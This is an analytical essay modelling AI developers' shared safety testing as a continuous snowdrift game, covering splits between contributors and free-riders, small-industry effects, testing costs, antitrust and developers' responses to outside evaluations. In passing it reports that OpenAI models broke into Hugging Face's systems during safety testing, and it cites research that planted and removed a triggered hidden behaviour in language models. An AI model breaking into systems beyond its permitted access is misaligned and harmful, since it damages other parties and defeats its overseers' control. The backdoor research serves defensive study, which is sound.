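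In the example where 91 per cent of developers contribute fully, moving to one level lowers the average contribution from 0.91 to 0.64 and the average payoff from 6.91 to 5.98. Sharing the original amount of work equally would have raised the average payoff to 7.17, but the total falls as developers move to one level. An industry in which nearly everyone contributes fully may therefore do better by tolerating a few free-riders.

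Divided contributors can also support incentives that equal contributors would not fund. In the model of *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game*, a reward fund turns each unit donated into 1.75 units, which the two partners share in proportion to their contributions to the joint project. If they contribute equally, a donor gets back only half of the 1.75 units, or 0.875, and so loses by donating.

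After a split, a full contributor paired with a free-rider receives the whole 1.75. If half of its partners are free-riders, its average return is about 1.31 per unit, so it gains by donating. The low contributors settle at 0.29 instead of zero because some work earns them a share of the fund. The average payoff, calculated from the final levels, is about 3.4, well above the 2.60 that everyone earned before the split. Part of this gain comes from the assumption that a reward is worth 75 per cent more than what the giver gives up. An industry fund would need a real source for that surplus, such as cheap access to computing power that its owner would otherwise leave idle.

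### Is merging more likely than lasting division?

Sasaki and Okada conclude that the continuous snowdrift game is "more likely" to bring different levels together than to keep them apart. They base this on a diagram in which each point is one snowdrift game, with S − P on one axis and R − T on the other. They compare the area where the groups merge with the area where they do not.

The comparison holds the cost curve fixed. For decelerating costs, they use c1 = 4.6 and c2 = −1, so the last bit of a full contribution costs 43 per cent less than the first. The table shows the same calculation with a second cost curve. Like theirs, it leaves out games in which further contributions would reduce the benefit.

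| | c2 = −1 | c2 = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in marginal cost from first to last bit | 43% | 87% |
| Area in which divided groups merge | 6.64 | 0.36 |
| Area in which a division lasts | 2.00 | 4.15 |
| Part of that area in which a uniform population also splits | 1.00 | 1.11 |

With the second cost curve, lasting division covers more than ten times as much of the diagram as merging. The two areas are equal when c2 is about −1.37, where the last bit of work costs about 60 per cent less than the first. The claim that merging is "more likely" therefore holds for moderately decelerating costs but fails for strongly decelerating ones.

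Even for a fixed cost curve, the areas in the diagram are not an estimate of how often contributions to real ventures merge into one level. Comparing the areas assumes that every combination of payoffs is equally common, and nothing suggests this is true of joint safety projects. We would learn more about AI developers from one well-measured cost curve than from the whole diagram.

The last two rows of the table differ because a division can last where a uniform population would never split. This happens in the earlier example of a tipping point, with b1 = 3.4, b2 = −0.5, c1 = 4 and c2 = −1.5. The two-choice payoffs are T = 2.9, R = 2.3, S = 0.4 and P = 0, which give a stable mix of 40 per cent contributors and 60 per cent free-riders. Small changes do not undo this mix because b2 is larger than c2. AI developers who are already divided may therefore stay divided, even if a uniform industry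 would not have split.

Divided groups merge if costs accelerate or rise in a straight line, whatever the other parameters are. In a snowdrift game with quadratic curves, b2 is always negative, so it is below c2, which is positive when costs accelerate and zero when they rise in a straight line.

*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* reports a compatible result for groups of more than two on a fixed network of contacts. When costs rise linearly and benefits level off, the model has one stable contribution level, which is 0.53 of the maximum in a worked example with groups of five. However, the simulated populations that moved to this level started out nearly uniform, so the simulations don't show whether a divided population on a network would do the same.

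### What could end a lasting division?

Developers who have already split into full contributors and free-riders can return to one level if payoffs change so that b2 falls below c2. Sasaki and Okada suggest raising the benefit of contributing when others free-ride, which increases S − P.

Suppose in the splitting example the first full contribution becomes worth 5.2 instead of 4.6, while a second still adds 1.8. Returns now diminish faster, and b2 falls from −1.4 to −1.7, below c2 = −1.6. Full contributors and free-riders then converge at 0.58. Stricter liability for accidents might have this effect if it made one good set of tests much more valuable than none but added little to the value of a second set.

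Sasaki and Okada compare this with whitefish species that have merged in European lakes as pollution added nutrients to the water. *Genomic signatures of relaxed disruptive selection associated with speciation reversal in whitefish* found fewer genetic signs of selection for differences between species in Alpine lakes that had received more nutrients. It proposes that the added nutrients disrupted the fishes' habitats and weakened this selection, so that the species interbred more. The parallel is loose, because the fish merge by mixing their genes, while each player in the snowdrift model copies a single other player.

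The design of rewards and penalties matters too. *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2023) studies a different game, played over several rounds, in which everyone benefits if enough players contribute. Each player has a fixed probability p of contributing in each round. Without incentives, a player's expected payoff is linear in p, so once the population reaches its balanced level, a player does equally well with any p.

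Glaubitz and Fu then add a reward for players who contribute in every round. A player who contributes with probability p in each of K rounds earns it with probability p to the power K, which rises slowly at first and steeply as p approaches 1. Someone who contributes half the time over five rounds has only a 3 per cent chance of the reward, so moderate effort gains little from it, and the population splits into players who always contribute and players who never do. A penalty for never contributing has the opposite effect. A small amount of effort avoids most of it, and the population stays at one level. The penalty turns the straight line into a hill, so by the argument used for the snowdrift game it should also draw together two groups that are already apart. For a safety consortium, this would favour charging members that do nothing over rewarding members with a perfect record.

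A division can also break down without a change in incentives. In a two-round version, Glaubitz and Fu let players base their second choice on what they did in the first. The population split into consistent contributors and consistent free-riders, but one group then collapsed. The survivors drifted back to the middle and split again. This cycle repeated, and its speed depended on the size and frequency of the random changes. When players' choices in the two rounds were correlated, even imperfectly, the division could last.

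## Does the result hold for a handful of developers?

The calculations so far assume an unlimited number of developers, and the simulations that confirm them used 10,000 individuals. With only 12 developers, luck strongly affects which contribution levels survive, and each developer's choice noticeably changes what its rivals earn.

### How chance removes differences

A split grows out of small differences between developers, and copying removes those differences even when all developers do equally well. If 12 developers each copy a level picked at random from the 12 in use, they will pick some levels two or three times and others not at all. Biologists call this process genetic drift. On average, each round of copying removes one-twelfth of the variance in contribution levels, so half of it is gone after eight rounds. With 8,000 developers, the same loss takes about 5,500 rounds.

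The incentive to leave the middle, which is very weak at first, has to outpace this loss.

Wakano and Iwasa (2013) measured the effect in *Evolutionary Branching in a Finite Population*, using the curves from Doebeli and Hauert's branching simulation, where the branching point is 0.6. Every individual played every other, and then a new generation of copies replaced the old one. Higher earners left more copies on average. One copy in a hundred differed from its original, typically by 0.02. The middle column of the table gives the results of Wakano and Iwasa's formula, explained below, for each population size.

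| Individuals (N) | 4μσ²(N − 1)²w₂ | What happened in the runs shown |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 102 | The population split as soon as it reached 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | It stayed near 0.6 for a time that varied widely between runs, then split |
| 200 | 0.06 | It stayed near 0.6 and did not split |

The formula comes from following the variance of the contribution levels, V, once the average has reached the branching point. In one round, V changes on average by

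((N − 1)/N)·(w₂·V² + μσ²) − V/N.

Here μ is the share of copies that differ from their original, and σ is the typical size of the difference. The quantity w₂ measures how strongly success increases with distance from the common level. In this game w₂ = 0.1, so an individual whose level is 0.1 away from the others' does 0.05 per cent better than they do.

In each round, random changes add a constant amount to the variance, V, the incentive to diverge adds an amount that grows with the square of V, and chance removes a fixed fraction of V. Random changes outweigh this loss when V is very small, and the incentive to diverge outweighs it when V is large. In between, there may be a range where chance removes more variance than the other two add, and a population that reaches it stops spreading out. With 200 individuals, V stops growing at about 0.0008, a typical distance of 0.03 from the average.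 The incentive to diverge would outweigh the loss only if V reached 0.049, a typical distance of 0.22.

That middle range disappears if

4μσ²(N − 1)²w₂ > 1,

and a split then needs no luck. If the value is below 1, the population has to wait for a run of chance events that carries V across the gap. Wakano and Iwasa show that the average wait grows exponentially as N falls. The boundary is gradual, since luck still governed the timing in the runs with 1,000 individuals, where the value is 1.6. They also found that only the product μσ² matters. Cutting the frequency of random changes to a quarter lengthened the wait as much as halving their size did.

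### The condition for twelve developers

With N = 12 and w₂ = 0.1, μσ² must exceed 1/(4 × 121 × 0.1), or about 0.02. Even if every developer made a random change in every round, the typical change would have to exceed 0.14 of the range from no contribution to full contribution. If only one developer in ten made a change each round, it would have to exceed 0.45.

These numbers are rough, because Wakano and Iwasa built the formula for larger populations. They checked their approximation of w₂ only for N above 100, and the equation for V assumes that contribution levels cluster in a bell shape around the average. With 12 developers and small random changes, the incentive to diverge would outweigh chance only at V = 0.91, which is impossible because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. Random changes of 0.14 in every round would scatter the developers over most of the scale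 even if payoffs had no effect. An observer might see high and low contributors, but the benefit and cost curves would explain little of the difference.

The value of w₂ is probably too high for AI developers as well. It depends on the share of a participant's earnings that comes from the joint project, which is about three-quarters in the simulated game. Suppose a developer in the splitting example earned only 1 per cent of its profit from shared safety work, and rivals copied one another on the basis of total profit. Then w₂ would be about 0.0015 and μσ² would have to exceed 1.3, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers that compared only the results of their safety programmes would respond much more strongly to differences in those results.

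Chance can also undo a split that has already happened. Débarre and Otto (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics of a quantitative trait in a finite asexual population*, distinguish three sizes of population among those where a split depends on chance. Splits almost never appear in very small populations, come and go in intermediate ones, and are likely to appear and last a long time in larger ones. Their model lets population size change with members' contributions, so it fits an industry that firms enter and leave somewhat better than a fixed-size model does.

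A dozen developers would belong to the first kind or perhaps the second. If some of them contributed much more than others for a few years and the difference then faded, that alone would not show that incentives had changed. A single moderate level would not be good evidence for the merging example either, since chance can keep a small group's contributions at one level under curves that would split a large group.

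### Larger joint projects

All the calculations so far put developers in pairs, but a safety project may have more participants. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, write the game for groups of n, in which each member receives B of the group's total contribution and pays C for its own. For a large population that forms such groups at random, the singular level with quadratic curves is

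x* = (b1 − c1) / (2·(c2 − n·b2)),

and the condition for branching becomes

n·b2 < c2 < b2.

The factor of two in the earlier condition was the number of developers in a pair. A larger group pulls a uniform population more strongly towards a middle level, but a single developer at that level faces the same trade-off as before, so the right-hand side of the condition does not change.

The range of cost curves that lead to a split is therefore wider for larger projects. Suppose b1 = 6, b2 = −0.7, c1 = 4.8 and c2 = −1.6. In pairs and groups of three, every developer gains by doing more until all contribute fully. In groups of four, n·b2 is −2.8, which is below c2, and contributions stop at 0.5 and split there. If developers in groups of four can choose only full contribution or none, a mix of half full contributors and half free-riders is stable. Each developer then earns 6.9 on average, compared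 with 9.6 if everyone contributed fully.

In the merging example, c2 is above b2, so the population does not split at any group size, and clusters of developers that already contribute at different levels still converge. But their common level falls from 0.5 in pairs to 0.21 in groups of four, because each developer can rely on more partners. In the splitting example, the level at which the population would split falls from 0.5 in pairs to 0.15 in groups of four. The total contribution to each project at that level also falls, from 1 to 0.6, although twice as many developers take part.

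### Copying the most successful rival

Small numbers also affect how a developer compares itself with others. Among 12 developers, one developer's contribution affects the average earnings of the rest, whereas in a large population it makes almost no difference.

Suppose 12 developers in the splitting example all contribute 0.5 and meet in pairs. If one raises its contribution to 0.6, its payoff rises from 2.600 to 2.602. Each of the other 11 partners with it in one project out of 11, so their average payoff rises too, to 2.628. The developer that contributed more now earns less than any of the others, so rivals that copy success won't copy it. If it had instead cut its contribution to 0.4, it would also have earned 2.602, but the others' average payoff would have fallen to 2.570, and they would have copied the cut.

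In general, each rival shares a fraction (n − 1)/(N − 1) of a developer's projects and receives that fraction of any extra benefit. What is left as an advantage over rivals is the extra benefit multiplied by

k = (N − n)/(N − 1),

minus the whole of the extra cost. Molina and Earn derive the same factor. Contributions therefore stop changing where k times the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, which is below the singular level of a large population. The table gives the level at which they stop when developers work in pairs.

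| Number of developers | k | Splitting example | Merging example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 |

In the splitting example with 12 developers, the average payoff at the common level falls from 2.60 to 2.01. Each developer could raise its own payoff by contributing more, at a rate of about 0.37 per unit, but this would help its rivals so much that the developer would look unsuccessful by comparison.

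Larger projects make the problem worse, since more of the benefit goes to rivals. With the curves from the splitting example, small contributions can grow from zero only if the number of developers, N, is larger than 5n − 4, where n is the number in each project. Projects of two, three and four therefore need more than 6, 11 and 16 developers respectively. Twelve developers that copied one another in small steps could barely sustain projects of three, at a contribution level of 0.03.

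Comparison with rivals also increases the reward for leaving the common level. A developer at a distance h from the others has an advantage of (k·b2 − c2)·h², and with 12 developers k·b2 − c2 is 0.33 instead of 0.2. This roughly doubles w₂. A split then requires a typical random change of 0.10 rather than 0.14, which is still a large change for every developer to make in every round.

Six developers all settle at zero contribution only if they change in small steps, and companies sometimes make larger changes. When all six contribute nothing, one that jumps to full contribution earns 1.40, while its rivals average 0.92. The rivals then have reason to copy it. Copying stops when one or two of the six contribute fully, which leaves the group split between full contributors and free-riders. With 12 developers, it stops at about five full contributors, and in a large population it stops at half.

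Such a split is fragile when there are only a few developers. With five contributors and seven free-riders, the two types earn nearly the same, so each developer copies one type or the other almost at random. The probability that all 12 copy a free-rider in the same round is about 1 in 640, and the group can also drift to all free-riders over several rounds.

The merging example is more robust. Molina and Earn show that in a finite population, a variant that loses while rare can still tend to take over, because it may do relatively better as it becomes more common. With quadratic curves, this can happen only if benefits accelerate. If returns diminish, a variant that loses when rare loses by more as it spreads, so a moderate level that beats rare variants also beats common ones. A variant can still take over by chance, and one that makes no difference to payoffs does so in a population of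 12 with probability one in 12.

Economists have studied the same effect in markets. Mark Schaffer pointed out in 1988 that in a finite population, a player can come out ahead by lowering its own payoff if it lowers everyone else's by more. In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo applied the idea to a few firms that sell the same product and copy the output of whichever earns most. A firm that produces more lowers the price for all of them but sells more at that price, so it earns more than the others and they copy it. Output rises until the price is as low as under full competition, although each firm would earn more by producing less. This rivalry benefits buyers, but in the safety game developers compete by cutting contributions instead of raising output, which reduces the amount of safety work.

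### One common pool

The effect is strongest when all developers share a single project, so that n equals N and k is zero. This may be the most realistic case for published tests, which every developer can use no matter who wrote them. All developers then receive the same benefit, and their payoffs differ only because of how much they contributed. As Molina and Earn note, whoever contributes least always does best, and contributions fall to zero.

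This happens even when a developer gains from raising its own contribution. Suppose six developers with the curves from the splitting example each put 0.05 into one pool, and each earns 1.438. One of them raises its contribution to 0.15. Its benefit rises by 0.502 and its cost by 0.448, so it now earns 1.492. The other five receive the same extra benefit at no cost and earn 1.940. If the first developer copies its higher-earning rivals, it will go back to 0.05. If it compared its payoff with its own earlier one instead, it would keep the increase, so the collapse depends on copying.

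This result does not depend on the curves. Copying in one pool removes contributions in both the merging and the splitting example. It removes large contributions as well as small ones, because a full contributor also earns less than everyone who contributes less.

In practice, copying may push contributions towards zero only weakly. AI developers' profits depend far more on their models, customers and computing costs than on their share of a testing programme. A company that imitates the industry's highest earner will also copy its level of safety spending, and the highest earner may not be the lowest contributor. Contributions would therefore change largely at random, with a slight downward trend that might take many rounds to show. The trend would be stronger if companies looked only at safety spending and copied rivals that got the same results for less money.

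### Developers with regular partners

AI companies choose their partners and keep them, so random meetings describe the industry poorly. In structured populations, each individual interacts only with certain others, usually its neighbours on a grid or network. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) cites earlier work in which such structure reduces the share of contributors in the two-choice snowdrift game.

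Spatial structure has a mixed effect when contributions are continuous. In *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, Hauert and Doebeli (2021) calculated the invasion fitness of a rare variant using pair approximation, which tracks how often each type has each other type as a neighbour. They compared the results with simulations of individuals. The calculation suggests that spatial structure suppresses ordinary branching through very small changes.

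In the simulations, however, structured populations also split in ways that the calculation misses. Structure can put a slightly different contribution level at a disadvantage while a very different one gains. Small variants then die out, and the population looks stable until a larger change, or a run of small changes in the same direction, gives some individuals a level different enough to gain. Hauert and Doebeli report that when selection is strong, so that small differences in payoff have large effects on who spreads, structured populations tend to split more readily than unstructured ones.

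This route to a split probably matters for companies, because a large budget change could take them straight across such a gap. So even if small adjustments all failed for a while, that would give little assurance that developers will keep contributing at similar levels. However, Hauert and Doebeli studied pairs, and a network of a dozen developers has little room for the separate neighbourhoods that spatial effects depend on.

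*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* extends the approach to group projects. Each individual on a network hosts one project, which its neighbours join, and also joins each neighbour's project. When everyone has four neighbours, each individual takes part in five projects of five members. One individual at a time then replaces its contribution level with a neighbour's, and is more likely to copy a more successful neighbour. The simulations placed 10,000 individuals on a square grid and ran for 10,000 generations.

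In groups of n, contributions stop changing where (n + 2)/n times the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. For groups of five, population structure multiplies the marginal benefit by 1.4. Individuals copy their neighbours, so contributors tend to end up next to other contributors and receive more of the benefits that contributors create. This is why the stable level mentioned earlier, for benefits that level off, is 0.53, while the same curves would give 0.46 in a large unstructured population.

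Having few developers has the opposite effect. When 12 developers form random groups of five, comparison with rivals multiplies the marginal benefit by 7/11, or about 0.64. A small industry with regular partners would be subject to both effects, and neither formula covers them together.

The same study also examines an S-shaped benefit, where contributions achieve little until their total approaches a threshold and then achieve a great deal. A shared incident database might work this way, since it becomes useful only when it holds enough reports to reveal patterns. Suppose that groups have five members, the full benefit is worth twice the cost of a full contribution, and the benefit curve is as steep as in the study's main example. The outcome then depends on the threshold:

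- If it is below about 0.5 of one full contribution, the group settles at one moderate level wherever it starts.
- If it is between about 0.5 and 4.5, there is a stable level and also a tipping point below it. With a threshold of 2.5, a population that starts above 0.40 settles at 0.60, and one that starts below 0.40 falls to zero.
- If it is above about 4.5, only the tipping point remains, and contributions go to zero or to the maximum.

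For a project with a mid-range threshold, a modest joint commitment at the start could decide whether any work gets done. Contributions would dwindle if members began at 0.35 each, but if they began at 0.45, they would end up contributing more than they had promised.

None of these cases produced a split, because the study assumes that each unit of contribution costs the same. As with pairs of developers, a split would require each additional unit to cost less than the one before.

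## How do the costs and benefits of shared safety testing rise?

A gradual split requires marginal costs to fall faster than marginal benefits as contributions grow (c2 below b2). No published study seems to have measured the cost or benefit curve for safety testing. Prices exist for individual tests, and there is some evidence on which resources are scarce and how much tests overlap. This evidence suggests which way the curves bend for some kinds of work, but it is not enough to estimate b2 and c2.

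The model also restricts how to measure a contribution. The benefit depends on the sum of developers' contributions, so the unit has to add up across developers, as completed tests do. Dollars don't add up this way, because two developers that each spend $1 million may both use half of it to build the same software, and together complete fewer tests than one developer that spends $2 million.

### What makes further testing cheaper

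Most published figures cover the computing needed to run a test. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents, puts the cost of testing seven agents about 1,000 times each at $1,500, although the prices and quantities it lists come to about $2,400. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs nine models through nine sets of tasks. One pass cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each pairing of a model with a task set, and eight passes, for more reliable results, would cost about $320,000. These tasks measure ability rather than safety, but they use the same kind of computing. Each pass costs the same, so the computing cost rises in proportion to the number of passes.

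Testing at scale brings savings because the set-up work is done only once, before the first run. NAS-Bench-101, a database for comparing methods of designing neural networks, is an extreme case. It took more than 100 years of processor time to build, according to Hugging Face. Without it, each comparison would have taken from one hour to more than 100 hours of computing.

Developers can also reuse data and software they built for other purposes. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that developers publish small "analog" models, trained like their large ones, so that outsiders can try out safety methods on them. They estimate that each model would cost $93,000, about 0.1 per cent of a large model's training budget. The cost is low partly because the developer already has the data and the training software. All four authors work at the company Martian, and they based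 the estimate on public cloud prices rather than any developer's accounts.

No developer seems to have published what it spends on building tests, or how its cost per test changes as its programme grows. Testers presumably get faster with practice, but there are no measurements of how much.

A set-up cost can split developers into contributors and free-riders even if further tests do not get cheaper fast enough to cause a gradual split. In the merging example, everyone contributes 0.5 and earns 3.25. A developer that stopped contributing would earn 3.075, so nobody stops. If any contribution first required a set-up cost of 0.5, about a quarter of what it costs to run a programme at the original contribution level, contributors would earn only 2.75. Some would then stop, because stopping would still earn them 3.075. The others would gain by contributing more, until about 42 per cent of developers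 contributed 0.85 each and 58 per cent contributed nothing. Developers in both groups would then earn 1.99.

Developers split this way by making one large change. They would keep contributing at the same level as each other if the set-up cost were below 0.175, so publishing good testing software could prevent the split by lowering that cost. Hugging Face describes one such effort, a common format for test results with converters for several widely used testing programs. Without such sharing, a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test.

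### What makes further testing more expensive

Specialists who can do the hardest tests are scarce. METR, a nonprofit, tests advanced models from several developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that METR had 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

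A developer that needs a few more testers can probably hire them at the going rate, but one that wants to double a large team may have to raise everyone's pay, which makes its costs accelerate. Rivals' hiring also pushes up pay, but the model leaves out this effect because C depends only on a developer's own contribution. Like a rise in c1, the effect would lower the level at which contributions settle without changing whether they split.

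Harder tests also need disproportionately more computing. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the longest cybersecurity task a model can complete four times out of five, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Raising the budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened that time from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. Testers therefore used twenty times as much computing to examine tasks seven times as long.

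Some test material has a market price. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). He would have to bid for them against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

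The largest testing bills still look small beside the cost of a new model. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating what AI can do at millions of dollars a year. One METR investigation examined an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. It used about $400,000 in computing credits donated by OpenAI, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post critical of METR. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so a large developer could run even repeated tests without giving up much product work. Outside testers are more constrained, since several often share one connection with a cap on use.

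The delay from safety testing may cost developers more than the computing does. Early tests can run alongside other preparations, but once the model is ready, each further day of testing postpones income and gives rivals time to catch up. Costs would therefore rise faster as testing gets longer. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, which fits this explanation, but there are no public figures for what a day's delay costs.

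### Confidentiality and antitrust law

Joint work can also expose a developer's secrets. Publishing a test reveals little about the developer's own models, but an outside team needs internal information to judge how a company trains and supervises its models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as computing and training details, is commercially sensitive. Deeper access exposes more valuable secrets, so this cost probably rises faster as a developer shares more.

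An evaluator that receives a developer's secrets also has to protect them. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March of that year, and that attackers searched its systems for weaknesses in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. Much of this spending is a set-up cost that an evaluator can spread over several developers, so the second developer to give the evaluator access may pay less than the first.

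Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, adds a legal risk that depends on the kind of work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation ranging from joint testing and incident reports to an agreement to pause development, and argues that even an unfounded fear of legal action can deter companies from working together. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed US bill meant to remove that deterrent for legitimate work on security risks.

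The sharpest dispute is about slowing development. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

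Testing and standards seem to carry less legal risk. One member of the Chamber's panel thought that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within current law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. The legal cost of tests and standards may therefore be mainly an initial review by lawyers. Legal costs would rise steeply once developers began to agree on what to release and when.

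### How contributions combine

Returns diminish faster when tests overlap more, and the questions in standard question-and-answer tests overlap a lot. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the widely used MMLU test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent. For tests in which models carry out long tasks, researchers could cut the work by only 50 to 70 per cent while preserving the models' ranking.

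This is good evidence that returns diminish quickly for standard tests and more slowly for long tasks. But the researchers wanted to reproduce scores and rankings, and a search for rare and dangerous failures might miss those failures if it dropped 99 per cent of its questions. Felstead also expects joint testing to cover individual developers' blind spots, which is another reason to think that different developers' tests overlap less. With less overlap, b2 is closer to zero, and decelerating costs are more likely to cause a split.

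Other work may achieve nothing until there is enough of it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that external evaluators embedded in AI companies may accomplish little if they lack access, resources or influence over decisions. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose earlier in development, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

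AISI has measured such thresholds for single tasks. In one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model it tested succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester that stopped at 10 million would have used a third of that budget and might have wrongly concluded that the models could not complete the attack. The thresholds differ across tasks, and AISI finds that total success over many tasks rises fairly smoothly with the budget. A threshold, and the tipping point it can create, is therefore more likely for one deep investigation than for a broad set of tests.

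The total may also matter less than the smallest or largest single contribution. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and the height of the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. He called this case "weakest link", and the opposite case, where only the best contribution counts, "best shot".

AI developers may be in the weakest-link position if an accident at one company would harm them all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares such an event to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and expects it to damage the whole industry's reputation.

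The table uses the curves from the merging example to show a developer's payoff when its partner contributes 0.5. In the first case, the benefit depends on the sum of the two contributions, as before. In the other two, it depends on twice the lower contribution or twice the higher one, so all three cases give the same payoff when both developers contribute equally.

| Own contribution | Sum counts | Lowest counts | Highest counts |
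|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.243 | 2.832 | 3.620 |
| 0.5 | 3.250 | 3.250 | 3.250 |
| 0.6 | 3.243 | 2.900 | 3.552 |

If the benefit depends on the lowest contribution, a developer loses heavily by doing either less or more than its partner. This keeps their contributions equal, but possibly very low. Suppose both contribute 0.2 and one then goes up to 0.3. It loses 0.410, because its extra work has no effect until its partner does the same. If the benefit depended on the sum of contributions instead, it would gain 0.137, so contributions would rise to 0.5 without any agreement.

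In the weakest-link case, where the lowest contribution decides everyone's benefit, any common level between 0 and 0.81 is stable. At 0.81 each of the two developers earns 3.81, the most that equal contributions can bring, and neither gains by cutting back. An agreement to contribute 0.81 would therefore need no enforcement, but without one the two might stay at 0.2. In a group of 12, a single developer at 0.2 would make any contribution above 0.2 from the other 11 useless. Real safety work probably depends less on the lowest contributor, since a careful developer at least makes its own accidents less likely.

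If only the highest contribution counts, a developer contributing 0.5 gains immediately by doing either more or less than its partner. One developer ends up contributing 0.81 and the other nothing, even if costs do not rise more slowly as contributions increase.

Published safety methods may work this way, because everyone can use the best one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden harmful behaviour in several language models and developed a correction on the smallest. When they applied the correction to two larger models, a trigger set off the behaviour less than 5 per cent of the time, down from about 100 per cent. Even the largest of these models was tiny by current standards, so this is only modest evidence that one developer's method would work for all the others.

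### How much of the benefit the contributor keeps

The curve B includes only what a developer itself gains. Suppose that in the splitting example a developer keeps a share r of the benefit and the rest goes to the public. Its net payoff from doing the whole job alone is then 4.6r − 3.2, which is positive only if r is above 0.70. Just below that, the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Below 0.5, two full contributors would each be worse off than if neither contributed, so developers would have no self-interested reason to want the work done, however much the public needed it.

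Contributions that change in small steps are even more fragile. The first bit of work costs 4.8 per unit and returns 6r, so contributions fall to zero once r drops below 0.80. In the merging example, the threshold is 0.66.

Developers keep more of the benefit from testing their own products than from work on wider risks. One reason, according to Trout, is that customers and liability law together give companies fairly good incentives to avoid product accidents, but weaker incentives to avoid a catastrophe that harms outsiders. The damages from such a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, which is the most it can lose. Trout works at a company that underwrites AI risks, but this argument does not depend on insurance being the right remedy.

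A contributor keeps the reputational benefit of its work if customers can tell careful developers from careless ones, but shares it with free-riders if customers judge the industry as a whole. Influence on standards is easier to keep, because only participants have a say in what the standards contain. Hugging Face similarly argues that whoever can afford the tests gets to write the published rankings. Neither advantage has a known monetary value.

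More direct evidence comes from how companies respond when outsiders test their models. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they selected 211 adverse ones that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

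Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, the team found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The team documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The true response rate is probably higher than 14 per cent, but nobody knows by how much. The team counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding, so the count would miss unannounced fixes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent, and notes that developers' own reports often mention outside evaluators with little detail about what they did.

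Even so, the result suggests that developers keep little of the benefit from this kind of testing. A company that expected customers or regulators to reward a repair would have reason to announce it. Such announcements are rare, so companies either made few repairs or expected little credit for them. Outside evaluations of severe risks may therefore be closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the tests companies run to protect their own products are.

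### Dividing the work by task

Shared safety work includes many tasks, and a developer that does nothing for one may do a lot for another. *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification* (Henriques, Ito and colleagues, 2021) models individuals that play two continuous snowdrift games at once. Each game has its own contribution level, and an individual's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from both. The condition for branching in each game is the same as before.

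A population that reaches the branching point in both games may split into one group that contributes to both tasks and another that contributes to neither, or into two groups that each specialise in one task. If the two tasks have identical cost and benefit curves, adaptive dynamics cannot predict which split will occur, because all small departures of the same size from the branching point raise payoffs equally.

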